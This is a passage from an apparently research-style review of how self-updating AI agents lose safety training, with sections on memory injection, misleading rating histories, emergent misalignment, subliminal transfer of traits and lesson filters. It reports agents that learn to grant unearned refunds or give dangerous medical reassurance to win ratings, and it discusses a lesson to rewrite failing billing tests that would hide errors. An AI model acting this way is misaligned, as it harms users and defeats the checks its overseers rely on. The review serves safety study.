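Text from outside can also end up in an agent's memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) found that malicious instructions from one session could persist and influence later sessions in all five memory systems they tested, though the effects varied considerably.

Adding a correct entry may not stop an agent from using a wrong one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that an agent can retrieve the newest version of a fact and still answer with an older one. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information made an old memory invalid. The models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question and had trouble recognising that one change should invalidate related memories. For example, if the billing code switched to dollars, a separate note about the smallest permitted charge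 might also be wrong.

Deleting the original entry from memory can leave copies of its contents in summaries. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in conversations, had the system store summaries, and then asked it to forget the codes. When the summaries recorded key facts, questioning the agent recovered about 20% of the codes both before and after the original messages were deleted. Cleaning or removing the summaries as well brought the figure to zero. The deletion test used only 50 sets of conversations, and it looked for exact copies of the codes, so it would miss a paraphrased secret.

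*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who later obtains every file and backup along with the current encryption keys. After ordinary deletion, this attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets. When each stored item had its own key, which was destroyed when the item was deleted, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied the secrets into other items. In the researchers' system, the key to a memory depends on the keys to everything the model saw when writing it, so forgetting one message also makes everything derived from it unreadable. The attacker recovered no secrets from this system.

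This also destroys memories that never contained the secret. If a user deletes a random share p of messages, a memory written from f messages survives with probability of about (1 − p)^f. At p = 1%, a memory written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one written from a hundred has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of the memories written from four-message windows and 73.0% of those written from whole sessions. The system can write new memories from the surviving messages, but this takes more calls to the model.

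A model may also be able to infer a secret from messages that never state it. Someone who deletes a diagnosis may leave behind clinic bookings and a request for time off. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets with such trails, then deleted the message that disclosed each one and anything derived from it. A model given the remaining evidence could still infer 85–99% of the secrets. Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a model, reduced this to 39–76%. Agents that had to search for the evidence themselves inferred fewer secrets, so an agent's failure to answer doesn't prove that the information is gone. These secrets were designed to be inferable, and ordinary ones may leave less evidence.

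Deletion from weights is even harder to verify. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering supposedly forgotten private information by changing how the model selects its output. It also reports that some models trained harder to forget became useless. Storing weights at lower precision can bring forgotten information back too, although *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) presents a method that withstood this.

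### Records, principles and weights compared

External memory doesn't always save money. *MemoryTax* (2026) compared several systems on one long conversation and found that building a memory with Mem0, which extracts facts in advance, cost more than answering all the questions with the full conversation in context. With Claude Opus 5.5, a coding agent that searched the raw conversation correctly answered every question that had a sound answer key, for less than half the cost of loading the full conversation.

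Training can also take more time and compute than external memory. In *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026), building a memory for competition mathematics took 10.5 hours, while reinforcement learning took 19.5. In Gou and colleagues' work, the teacher wrote up to 2.79 times as many tokens as the agent's records contained. An agent that reads a full record must process all its tokens at every use, so distillation would need fewer tokens overall after about three uses of each record. The real break-even point is probably higher, because generating text usually costs more than reading it and the training itself adds to the cost.

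Most entries in the following table come from different experiments, so they show typical strengths and problems more than they rank the methods. In the most direct comparison, by Gou and colleagues, an agent did better on practised software tasks when its experience was in context than when it was in its weights.

| | Stored records | Stored principles and summaries | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
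| Cost | Searching them cost less than half as much as loading everything (*MemoryTax*) | Extracting facts cost more than reading the whole conversation (*MemoryTax*) | Reinforcement learning took 19.5 hours, against 10.5 to build a memory (*Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*) |
| Generalisation | 80.5% after practice on the same task, 71.0% with records of an easier one added (Hu, Long and Wang) | 65.5% after practice on the same task, 72.0% with lessons from an easier one added (Hu, Long and Wang) | New software tasks rose from 4.6% to 8.8% (Gou and colleagues) |
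| Correction | A model may use an old fact even with the new one in context (*When Retrieval Is Not Enough*) | Repeated rewriting gave 43.2%, against 76.6% for keeping records (Zhang, Lin and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on a new skill cut older abilities from 65.5% to 56.0%, but self-distillation left them at 65.4% (Shenfeld and colleagues) |
| Deletion | Other records still revealed 85–99% of secrets (Zhang, Cao and colleagues) | About 20% of codes survived in summaries until the system cleaned those too (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) | Tests recovered supposedly forgotten information (*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*) |

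## What self-updating does to safety training

An agent that learns from its work can become more capable and less careful at the same time. Developers usually teach a model general skills first and then train it to refuse harmful requests. Later experience can weaken this safety training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after they improved themselves, and most became less safe.

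"Your Agent May Misevolve" introduced the term misevolution for harm that arises as an agent updates itself. It needs no attacker, and no person selects the data that the agent learns from. The paper studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of model calls through which it handles a task).

### Training on self-made tasks

Absolute-Zero trains a model by reinforcement learning on coding problems that the model invents and tries to solve, using a Python program to check the results. Shao and colleagues tested four such models on three collections of harmful requests and on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code. The table gives percentages before and after self-training, where higher is safer.

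| Starting model (Qwen2.5) | HarmBench, safe answers | HEx-PHI, safe answers | SALAD-Bench, safe answers | RedCode-Gen, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

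All 14 scores fell. The smaller Coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before self-training and only one afterwards. When the researchers repeated the training on two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

These models are not ideal for studying the loss of safety training. The two Base models had been pretrained but not trained to act as assistants, so they had little safety training to lose. An answer can also count as safe because the model lacks the skill to give harmful help. In that case, better coding would lower the safety score without making the model more willing to give it, though this doesn't explain the drop in refusals.

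SEAgent, which operates a computer and builds its own curriculum from its failures, started from a model that had already had such later training. Its success rate on tasks in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. On RiOSWorld, a safety test for computer-using agents, the rate at which it completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Part of this increase may reflect greater competence, but the agent also showed unsafe intentions more often in most categories and carried out harmful instructions that the original model had refused. On phishing websites, its rate of unsafe actions rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

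### Harmless lessons in memory

Freezing the weights doesn't prevent the problem. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model, collect strategies from ordinary software tasks over three rounds. On a sample of 50 tasks, its success rate rose from 46% to 60%. But with the strategies in its context, its refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of those requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

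Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, also found that storing experience from harmless tasks alone made agents more likely to carry out harmful ones. The rate rose for all seven models on all three tests, which were set in web browsers and a simulated household. On one browser test, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

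They attribute this to what the experience contains. A record of a finished job shows how to get something done, and harmless jobs provide no examples of stopping. Loading more of these records made the agents less safe, even though each record was harmless on its own.

To check whether longer prompts caused the increase, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 51% with experience gathered during use and 37% with neither. This rules out length as the main cause. But the agent wasn't necessarily following particular lessons, because irrelevant records of completed jobs might also encourage it to act. This possibility is worth testing, since a team with some of the same members had found that replacing an agent's lessons with irrelevant advice often made little difference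 to its success rate.

Some of the new unsafe behaviour also appeared because the agent could now complete tasks it had previously failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household setting, experience turned some safe responses into unsafe ones, and in 38.9% of these cases the main cause was that experience had fixed a formatting problem that previously stopped the agent from completing the task. This share was much smaller in most other settings.

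### Learning the wrong lesson from ratings

An agent can also learn to seek good ratings in ways that harm its user or employer. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case included a history of actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one service case, refunds had earned high ratings, and the agent gave a refund to a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy.

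None of the seven models tested behaved unsafely without the history. With it, they gave unsafe responses in 191 of 280 cases, in a run that people also graded. GPT-5 gave the fewest, 14 out of 40, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 39. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to call an ambulance, and explained that the emergency mattered more than the poor ratings for such advice.

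The change can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent remained stable until about round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. This is one simulated history, tested with ten questions, but it is a clear example of a single entry changing an agent's later behaviour.

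*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on 11 newer models. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of unsafe responses without and with a misleading history, based on ten cases in each domain. The last two give unsafe outcomes when the agent could reuse its own tools or adopt software from elsewhere.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Reusing its own tool | Adopting malicious software |
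|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 24 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 40 | 86 |
| Qwen3-max | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 | 44 | 94 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 40 | 44 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 | 56 | 95 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 70 → 90 | 10 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 | 32 | 88 |
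| GLM-4.7 | 80 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 | 44 | 93 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 | 48 | 94 |
| Kimi K2 | 60 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 40 | 40 | 88 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 50 → 80 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 50 | 52 | 89 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 0 → 30 | 52 | 82 |

On average, the history raised the rate of unsafe responses from 1% to 89% in service, but only from 1% to 32% in finance. Shao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern and suggested that requests involving crime or danger to life trigger a model's safety training more strongly than requests about refunds.

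Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses, so a model can resist a misleading history in its context. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.2 gave 25 unsafe responses out of 40, compared with 14 for GPT-5 in the earlier study. The two studies may not be strictly comparable, because without any history the newer models were already unsafe in about half of the sales cases, while the earlier ones were never unsafe.

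Experience can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file holding their core instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded less often on all four models. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 53% to 33%, but for two of the others, the attacks succeeded on only one fewer page. Safety was the topic of 34 of the forum's 100 most popular posts, so the agents had plenty of cautious advice to absorb.

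### Tools and workflows

An agent that writes a tool for one job may reuse it where it is unsafe. Shao and colleagues wrote a case in which an agent makes a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then later uses it on medical records, leaving ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average.

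They also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Even the most careful of six models refused only 7.28% of these projects. Liu and colleagues report that all their models had a rate of zero on both tool tests before self-evolution, but an agent can't misuse a tool before it has made or adopted one. These results therefore show how careless agents are with code, but are only weak evidence about whether self-updating weakens safety training.

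The workflow experiment does compare an agent before and after a change. A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to arrange calls to Qwen2.5-72B on harmless coding problems. The best arrangement made three attempts at each problem and then had the model choose among them. Accuracy on validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. When choosing, the model tended to pick the more detailed answer, which could be the more harmful one. The search changed neither the model's weights nor any stored lessons.

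### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the training data were harmless. In later work, Qi argued that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If so, a small change in how the model begins its answers could undo much of that training.

Absolute-Zero extends this finding to data that a model generates for itself. Shao and colleagues examined the generated problems and solutions and found ordinary coding work with nothing openly unsafe, so a filter for harmful content alone would have removed none of it.

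They then used the correct solutions for supervised fine-tuning of the original 7-billion-weight Coder model. Its rate of safe answers on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. They conclude that optimisation pressure may be a root cause of the decline. The comparison shows that the training method matters, although it has only one result for each method. It also fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a model forgets less when it trains on its own current attempts than when it imitates fixed examples.

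One simple explanation is forgetting. The coding data contain no requests that call for a refusal, so the loss doesn't rise when an update makes refusals less likely. Harmless notes have a similar gap because they also show the agent only how to proceed.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning models to write insecure code. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used this method to create a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Fine-tuning on secure code left the model aligned, and so did fine-tuning on insecure code that the prompt explicitly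 requested. The code's apparent purpose therefore seems to matter, as well as its flaws.

A self-updating agent could produce and train on such data by accident, for example insecure code that passed all of the company's tests. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, with 27 to 235 billion weights, on mistaken answers in mathematics, coding and medicine. The models became more dishonest in general, as measured by comparing their answers under pressure with the answers they had given when asked neutrally. Training on subtle mistakes often increased dishonesty as much as training on severe ones.

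When wrong medical answers made up 1% of otherwise clean fine-tuning data, dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points in one model and 24 in another. These increases are relative to the models before any fine-tuning, so part of them may come from the clean data. Dishonesty fell as the share of wrong answers fell, which suggests that the wrong answers contributed.

The other experiment is closer to an agent learning on the job. Simulated users rated conversations, and the model trained on the ones they liked. When some users had biased preferences, the model became more dishonest, especially under supervised fine-tuning. KTO, which learns from both good and bad ratings, increased dishonesty less. A coding assistant that trains on accepted suggestions would face the same basic problem, though real users may give noisier and less consistent feedback than simulated ones.

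### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded everything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The share of answers in which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. They call this subliminal learning because the copy acquires a trait from data unrelated in meaning to that trait.

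Misalignment was transmitted in the same way. The researchers had a misaligned GPT-4.1 write number sequences, then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions. Another student, trained on the misaligned model's written reasoning about school mathematics, filtered to remove wrong answers and anything suspicious, gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control students.

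In these experiments, the trait passed on only when teacher and student had the same starting model or closely matched ones. A theorem in the paper helps explain why. Suppose a small change Δ to the starting weights gave the teacher its trait, and let the table J record how strongly each output on the training data depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to reduce half the squared difference, a step of size ε moves its weights by εJᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

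Δ · (εJᵀJΔ) = ε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the data are about. It also generally lowers the loss that the teacher was trained on to acquire its trait. The argument covers a single small step and assumes that the student and teacher start from the same weights, because the same change to a different network could have a different effect.

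Self-training meets this condition because the teacher is an earlier version of the student. But an agent that continues training on its own output already has its teacher's traits. Subliminal learning matters more when teacher and student differ. In context distillation, for example, the teacher's notes might change its behaviour in ways unrelated to the task, and the student could absorb those changes too. Subliminal learning could also undermine a reset. Suppose the billing agent becomes careless, and its supplier restores the original weights and retrains them on the agent's best records. Those records could bring back some of the carelessness even if every line of code in them is correct.

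Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a chain of such fresh starts in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a model to prefer owls, then trained ten successive generations from the same original weights, each on numbers generated by the one before. The owl-trained model mentioned owls in every test answer, the first generation after it in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%, so the trait faded slowly instead of building up. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

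Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. A behavioural test run under different conditions from training could therefore miss a trait the model still has.

### Replications and limits

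Other researchers have reproduced subliminal learning, but its strength varies greatly. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed it in Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump raised the student's mentions of Trump from about 0.06% to 78%. Yet for some animals, training on numbers from a teacher that favoured the animal weakened the student's preference for it. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, for unknown reasons. Ordinary language can also carry traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), faithful paraphrases strongly transmitted two of five traits in GPT-4.1 nano.

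A shared starting model greatly helps a student pick up its teacher's preference, but it isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on numbers from many related teachers. Among the small Pythia runs where the student's preference exceeded that of every control, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, but only 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order.

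Tang and colleagues also found transfer in on-policy distillation, where screening the student's text can't remove a signal carried by the teacher's probabilities. They found it again when they trained all of a small model's weights, although Vo and colleagues report that earlier work had found the effect disappeared without LoRA adapters.

These replications used harmless preferences, so they support the mechanism but don't directly confirm that misalignment spreads this way. Testing only for the teacher's trait may also underestimate the effect, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students can pick up related traits.

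### From test models to frontier agents

Researchers can't freely retrain a frontier company's model, so most of the evidence on self-training comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. A frontier model may have more robust safety training, but it also has more safe behavior that self-training could erode. Experiments on the small models show that seemingly harmless self-training can reduce safety, and they can help explain why, but they don't show how large the loss would be in a frontier agent.

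Tests of memory are easier to run on commercial models, but many are staged. Shao and colleagues wrote the misleading histories for their 40 cases themselves, so their results show that a model will often follow such a history, but not how often real customers would create one. Grading is a smaller concern, since human graders disagreed with the automatic judge on at most two of the 40 cases for any model.

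A good result on one test is only limited evidence that an agent is safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every misleading history in the tests by Liu and colleagues, but harmless experience made it carry out harmful tasks more often in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. None of the memory and tool tests included a model released after January 2026, so they may overstate or understate the problem in current agents.

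### Repairing the damage

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each route. For the weights, they trained the model on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety, using direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better answer in each pair. For memory, they told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the choosing step to avoid unsafe answers.

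| What changed | Measure | Original | After self-improvement | After remedy | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory | Refusals of malicious-code requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory | Unsafe responses after misleading ratings | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow | Refusals of malicious-code requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

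Safety retraining recovered the largest share of the lost answers, 13 of 18, but 18 was a small loss out of 400. This model also had the smallest drop on HarmBench of the four models. The researchers didn't try retraining on the Coder models, which had lost nearly all their refusals. They also didn't report whether the retrained model kept its new coding skills. An agent that keeps training itself might need safety retraining after every round.

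Warnings worked better against malicious software than against misleading ratings, at least for some models. When Liu and colleagues reminded agents that outside code might be unsafe, Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate fell from 95% to 3%, while Seed-OSS-36B's stayed at 89%. Against misleading ratings in customer service, warnings lowered the average rate of unsafe responses only from 89% to 80%.

Zhao and colleagues found that adding examples of refusals to the agent's memory largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour. However, the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too readily. A company that added such examples would need to test the agent on ordinary work as well as harmful requests.

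The experiments don't establish whether updating weights or updating memory reduces safety more, because none of them updated the same model both ways. On requests for malicious code, memory lowered Qwen3-Coder-480B's refusal rate by 45 percentage points, while self-training lowered the rates of the two smaller Coder models by about 31 and 28 points. But the smaller models started with much lower refusal rates and lost a larger fraction of them.

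Memory is easier to repair, because the company can try to delete only the harmful entry, such as the record of the refund that earned a high rating. Deleting one entry won't work when the harm comes from many records that are harmless on their own, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The company may then have to clear the whole memory, which restores the frozen model's original behaviour.

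## Filters that decide what is absorbed

Wu and colleagues thought that irrelevant principles had spoiled their absorption test, so they proposed a relevance model to weigh each principle first. Because a relevant lesson can still be wrong or unsafe, other filters use its past results, attempts to refute it, a vote among several models, or a measure of how it would change the model's character. A developer can also absorb the lesson and then test the whole agent. Most of the experiments used notes that a frozen model reads, so they show how well filters catch bad lessons but not what happens when a model trains on the lessons that pass.

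A single bad lesson can show how the filters differ. Suppose the billing agent finds an outdated test that expects a charge of 20 where 2000 is correct. It changes the test, an engineer accepts the work, and the agent stores the lesson "When a billing test fails on the amount, change the amount that the test expects." That was the right fix in this case, but usually the code is wrong, and an agent that follows the lesson will then hide its own mistakes.

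### Relevance

A relevance filter passes on a lesson only if it fits the current situation well enough. Chen and colleagues' step-wise selector is the clearest success of this kind. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, tried a simpler version, a numerical cutoff for retrieving stored lessons. Their agent's success rate was 86.2% with a loose cutoff of 0.6, 88.6% at 0.8 and 88.1% at 0.9, so the exact setting made little difference.

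The number of lessons mattered more. The agent succeeded 78.1% of the time without lessons. With one, two or three lessons from a pool that several models had checked, it succeeded 86.0%, 87.5% and 88.6% of the time. With lessons from ReasoningBank, which has no such check, its success rate fell from 82.5% with one lesson to 81.0% with two and 79.3% with three. EvolveR also retrieves three principles at a time, so the decline fits Wu and colleagues' suspicion that the extra ones do harm. Zhu and colleagues caution that the decline could come from wrong advice, irrelevant advice or more text, and they show no repeated runs.

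The bad billing lesson would pass any relevance filter because it is relevant to every failed billing test, and those are the tests where it could do damage.

### Separate adapters for separate tasks

Relevance can also determine where in the weights a lesson goes. *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (Kang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents MoE-CL, which gives each task its own LoRA adapter. Training on later tasks leaves that adapter unchanged. All tasks also share one adapter, and a small network sets how much the shared and task-specific adapters each contribute to an answer.

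The shared adapter should hold only what is useful across tasks. To achieve this, the researchers add a classifier that tries to guess the current task from the shared adapter's output. The training loss is

L = L_task − α·L_guess

where L_task measures errors on the task, L_guess measures the classifier's errors and α is 0.1. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls when the classifier guesses badly, so training pushes task-specific detail out of the shared adapter. Machine-learning researchers call such a contest between two networks adversarial training.

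On four public text-classification tasks, learned one after another, MoE-CL averaged 80.5% accuracy. Separate adapters with no shared one averaged 76.6%, and a single adapter trained on each task in turn averaged only 26.7%. On three content-moderation tasks from the company Tencent, MoE-CL averaged 63.4%, the separate adapters 53.3%, and the single adapter 60.7%. The single adapter probably did so much better on the Tencent tasks because they resemble each other. It also lost slightly less accuracy on earlier tasks than MoE-CL did, 3.0 points compared with 3.5.

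Kang and colleagues also compared MoE-CL offline with Tencent's production system. They measured the share of items each system could approve or block confidently enough to skip human review. MoE-CL raised this share from 13.5% to 28.8% on a video platform and from 34.2% to 37.4% on a social platform. The paper presents the first result as a 15.3% cut in the cost of manual review. It doesn't report how many of the automatic decisions were correct, and a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

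MoE-CL learned from labelled examples, so these results concern interference between tasks, not mistaken lessons. The design would probably store the bad billing lesson in the billing adapter. That would protect the agent's other work, but its billing work would be worse until someone noticed the problem. The company could then discard the adapter.

### Past success and age

EvolveR uses a usage score to keep principles that agents have used successfully. The score doesn't measure whether a principle caused the success, and it is also imprecise. The surviving principles averaged between 8 and 24 uses, depending on when in training the agent wrote them. After 12 uses, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the score can barely distinguish a principle that works 40% of the time from one that works 60%. Even among high-scoring principles, 8% were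 wrong or misleading.

The bad billing lesson would score high because an agent that rewrites a failing test always passes it. Five uses would give five successes and a score of 6/7, or 0.86. The score would reveal the problem only if someone measured success in a way the agent couldn't alter, such as by checking what customers paid.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose checking new memories for contradictions and discounting old ones. They borrow a formula for the value of a memory:

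w(t) = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last retrieved the memory successfully, η sets how fast its value falls and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η = 30 days and κ = 1, a memory keeps 37% of its value after a month and 5% after three months. The framework is conceptual, so there are no test results. The decay would help with facts that go out of date, but each successful retrieval resets t to zero, so the bad billing lesson would not fade as long as billing tests kept failing. A contradiction check could catch the lesson if the agent's memory already held a trusted note that the tests define the correct charges.

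### Attempts to refute a lesson

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents falsification-gated self-evolution (FGSE), a method that treats each lesson as a hypothesis and tries to refute it before storing it.

The agent first turns its lesson into a structured rule. The rule says when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and which automatic check will measure success. The system then gives the rule to the agent temporarily and compares its results with and without it on three sets of cases. Eight are cases where the rule should help. Sixteen are meant to break it, for example because they look similar but call for a different action. The last sixteen are old tasks that the agent could already do. With the default settings, the system stores a rule only if

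G ≥ 0.03, F ≤ 0.05 and R ≤ 0.01

where G is the average gain on the first set, F the share of the second set where the rule does harm or lacks its expected effect, and R the average loss on the old tasks. A useful rule that fails in a clearly separable group of cases gets one chance at a narrower condition. A calendar agent, for instance, learned to edit the existing event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This helped, but it failed 3 of the 16 cases meant to break it, including requests for a second event. After the system limited the rule to explicit requests to move a single matching event, it failed none, and its gain fell only from 10.4% to 7.6%.

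In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate rules. It rejected 101 others that had cleared the threshold for gain, so a filter that looked only at improvement would have let all of those in. Removing parts of the method shows what each contributes. WebArena is a test of web browsing, and a harmful rule is one that lowered performance on separate cases after the system had stored it:

| Version | WebArena success | Stored rules that were harmful |
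|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| No check on old tasks | 38.2% | 8.1% |
| Language model as judge, instead of automatic checks | 36.7% | 9.4% |
| No cases meant to break the rule | 37.4% | 10.6% |

The language-model judge did badly on both measures. This supports testing a lesson by running it rather than asking a model whether it looks sound, at least where a reliable automatic check exists.

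But sixteen cases is a small sample. A 5% threshold allows no failures among them, yet a rule that does harm in 10% of such cases would still pass nearly one time in five. To be 95% confident that a rule fails at most 5% of the time, the system would need 59 cases without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove that a stricter version of their gate is reliable given enough fresh cases, but the proof covers only cases like those the system generates. Testing also takes a lot of computation, since each finished job can produce three candidate rules with 40 cases each, and the agent has to attempt every case with and without the rule.

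FGSE would probably catch the bad billing lesson, because an obvious way to break the lesson is to supply faulty code with a correct test. It might then narrow the lesson to cases where the company has changed its specification. But the agent must not be able to change the automatic check. If the check is the same test suite that the lesson tells the agent to edit, the lesson will always pass.

### Agreement between models

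In some settings, an agent can't test a lesson by running it, and its own opinion of the lesson is a poor substitute. Zhu and colleagues describe a self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes a mistake, defends it when reflecting on the job, and stores the defence as advice. In their example, an airline doesn't let customers pay for changes with travel certificates. After the system rejects such a payment, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

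*Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap*, which first appeared in June 2026, proposes a remedy called Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV). Two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons. The first two models then review every lesson separately, and the system stores only those that both approve.

People who didn't know which system had written each lesson found the trap in 5% of EDV's lessons from an online-shopping test. The rate was 11% for a system in which a single model compared four of its own attempts, and 22% for an agent that reflected on one attempt. On new customer-service tasks, agents using EDV's lessons succeeded 85.1% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the single-model system and 76.4% without memory.

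The researchers also had people mark a pool of proposed lessons as right or wrong. Scaled to 100 right and 25 wrong lessons, the results were:

| Lessons kept | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 25 |
| Approved by the first reviewer | 90 | 10 |
| Approved by the second reviewer | 88 | 8 |
| Approved by both | 82 | 3 |
| Same number, chosen at random | 68 | 17 |

These figures allow a rough check on whether the two models tended to make the same mistakes. The first reviewer approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the second approved 32%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both reviewers would have approved the same 13% or so of the wrong lessons. The actual figure was 12%, which is encouraging, but the paper doesn't give the size of the pool. The percentages would fit a pool of only 125, in which case the comparison rests on three lessons.

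Wrong lessons also affected behaviour. In 60 attempts at tasks where the agent retrieved a wrong lesson, it repeated the error in half and succeeded in 40%. Removing the lesson raised success to 55%, and correcting it raised success to 65%. Zhao and colleagues had found that the content of lessons often makes little difference, but the researchers here selected cases because the agent had retrieved specific bad advice.

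The vote contributes only part of EDV's benefit. On shopping tasks the agent had seen before, adding the vote raised success from 87.1% to 88.6%. The reviewers judge a lesson without running it, and because they attempted the task themselves, they may share any misconception behind it.

The bad billing lesson is a difficult case for these filters. Changing the outdated test was correct, and the record supports it, so the lesson isn't a self-confirmation trap. EDV tells reviewers to reject lessons that are too general, and a model that knows ordinary programming practice would probably reject it, but both could still approve it.

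### Effects on the model's character

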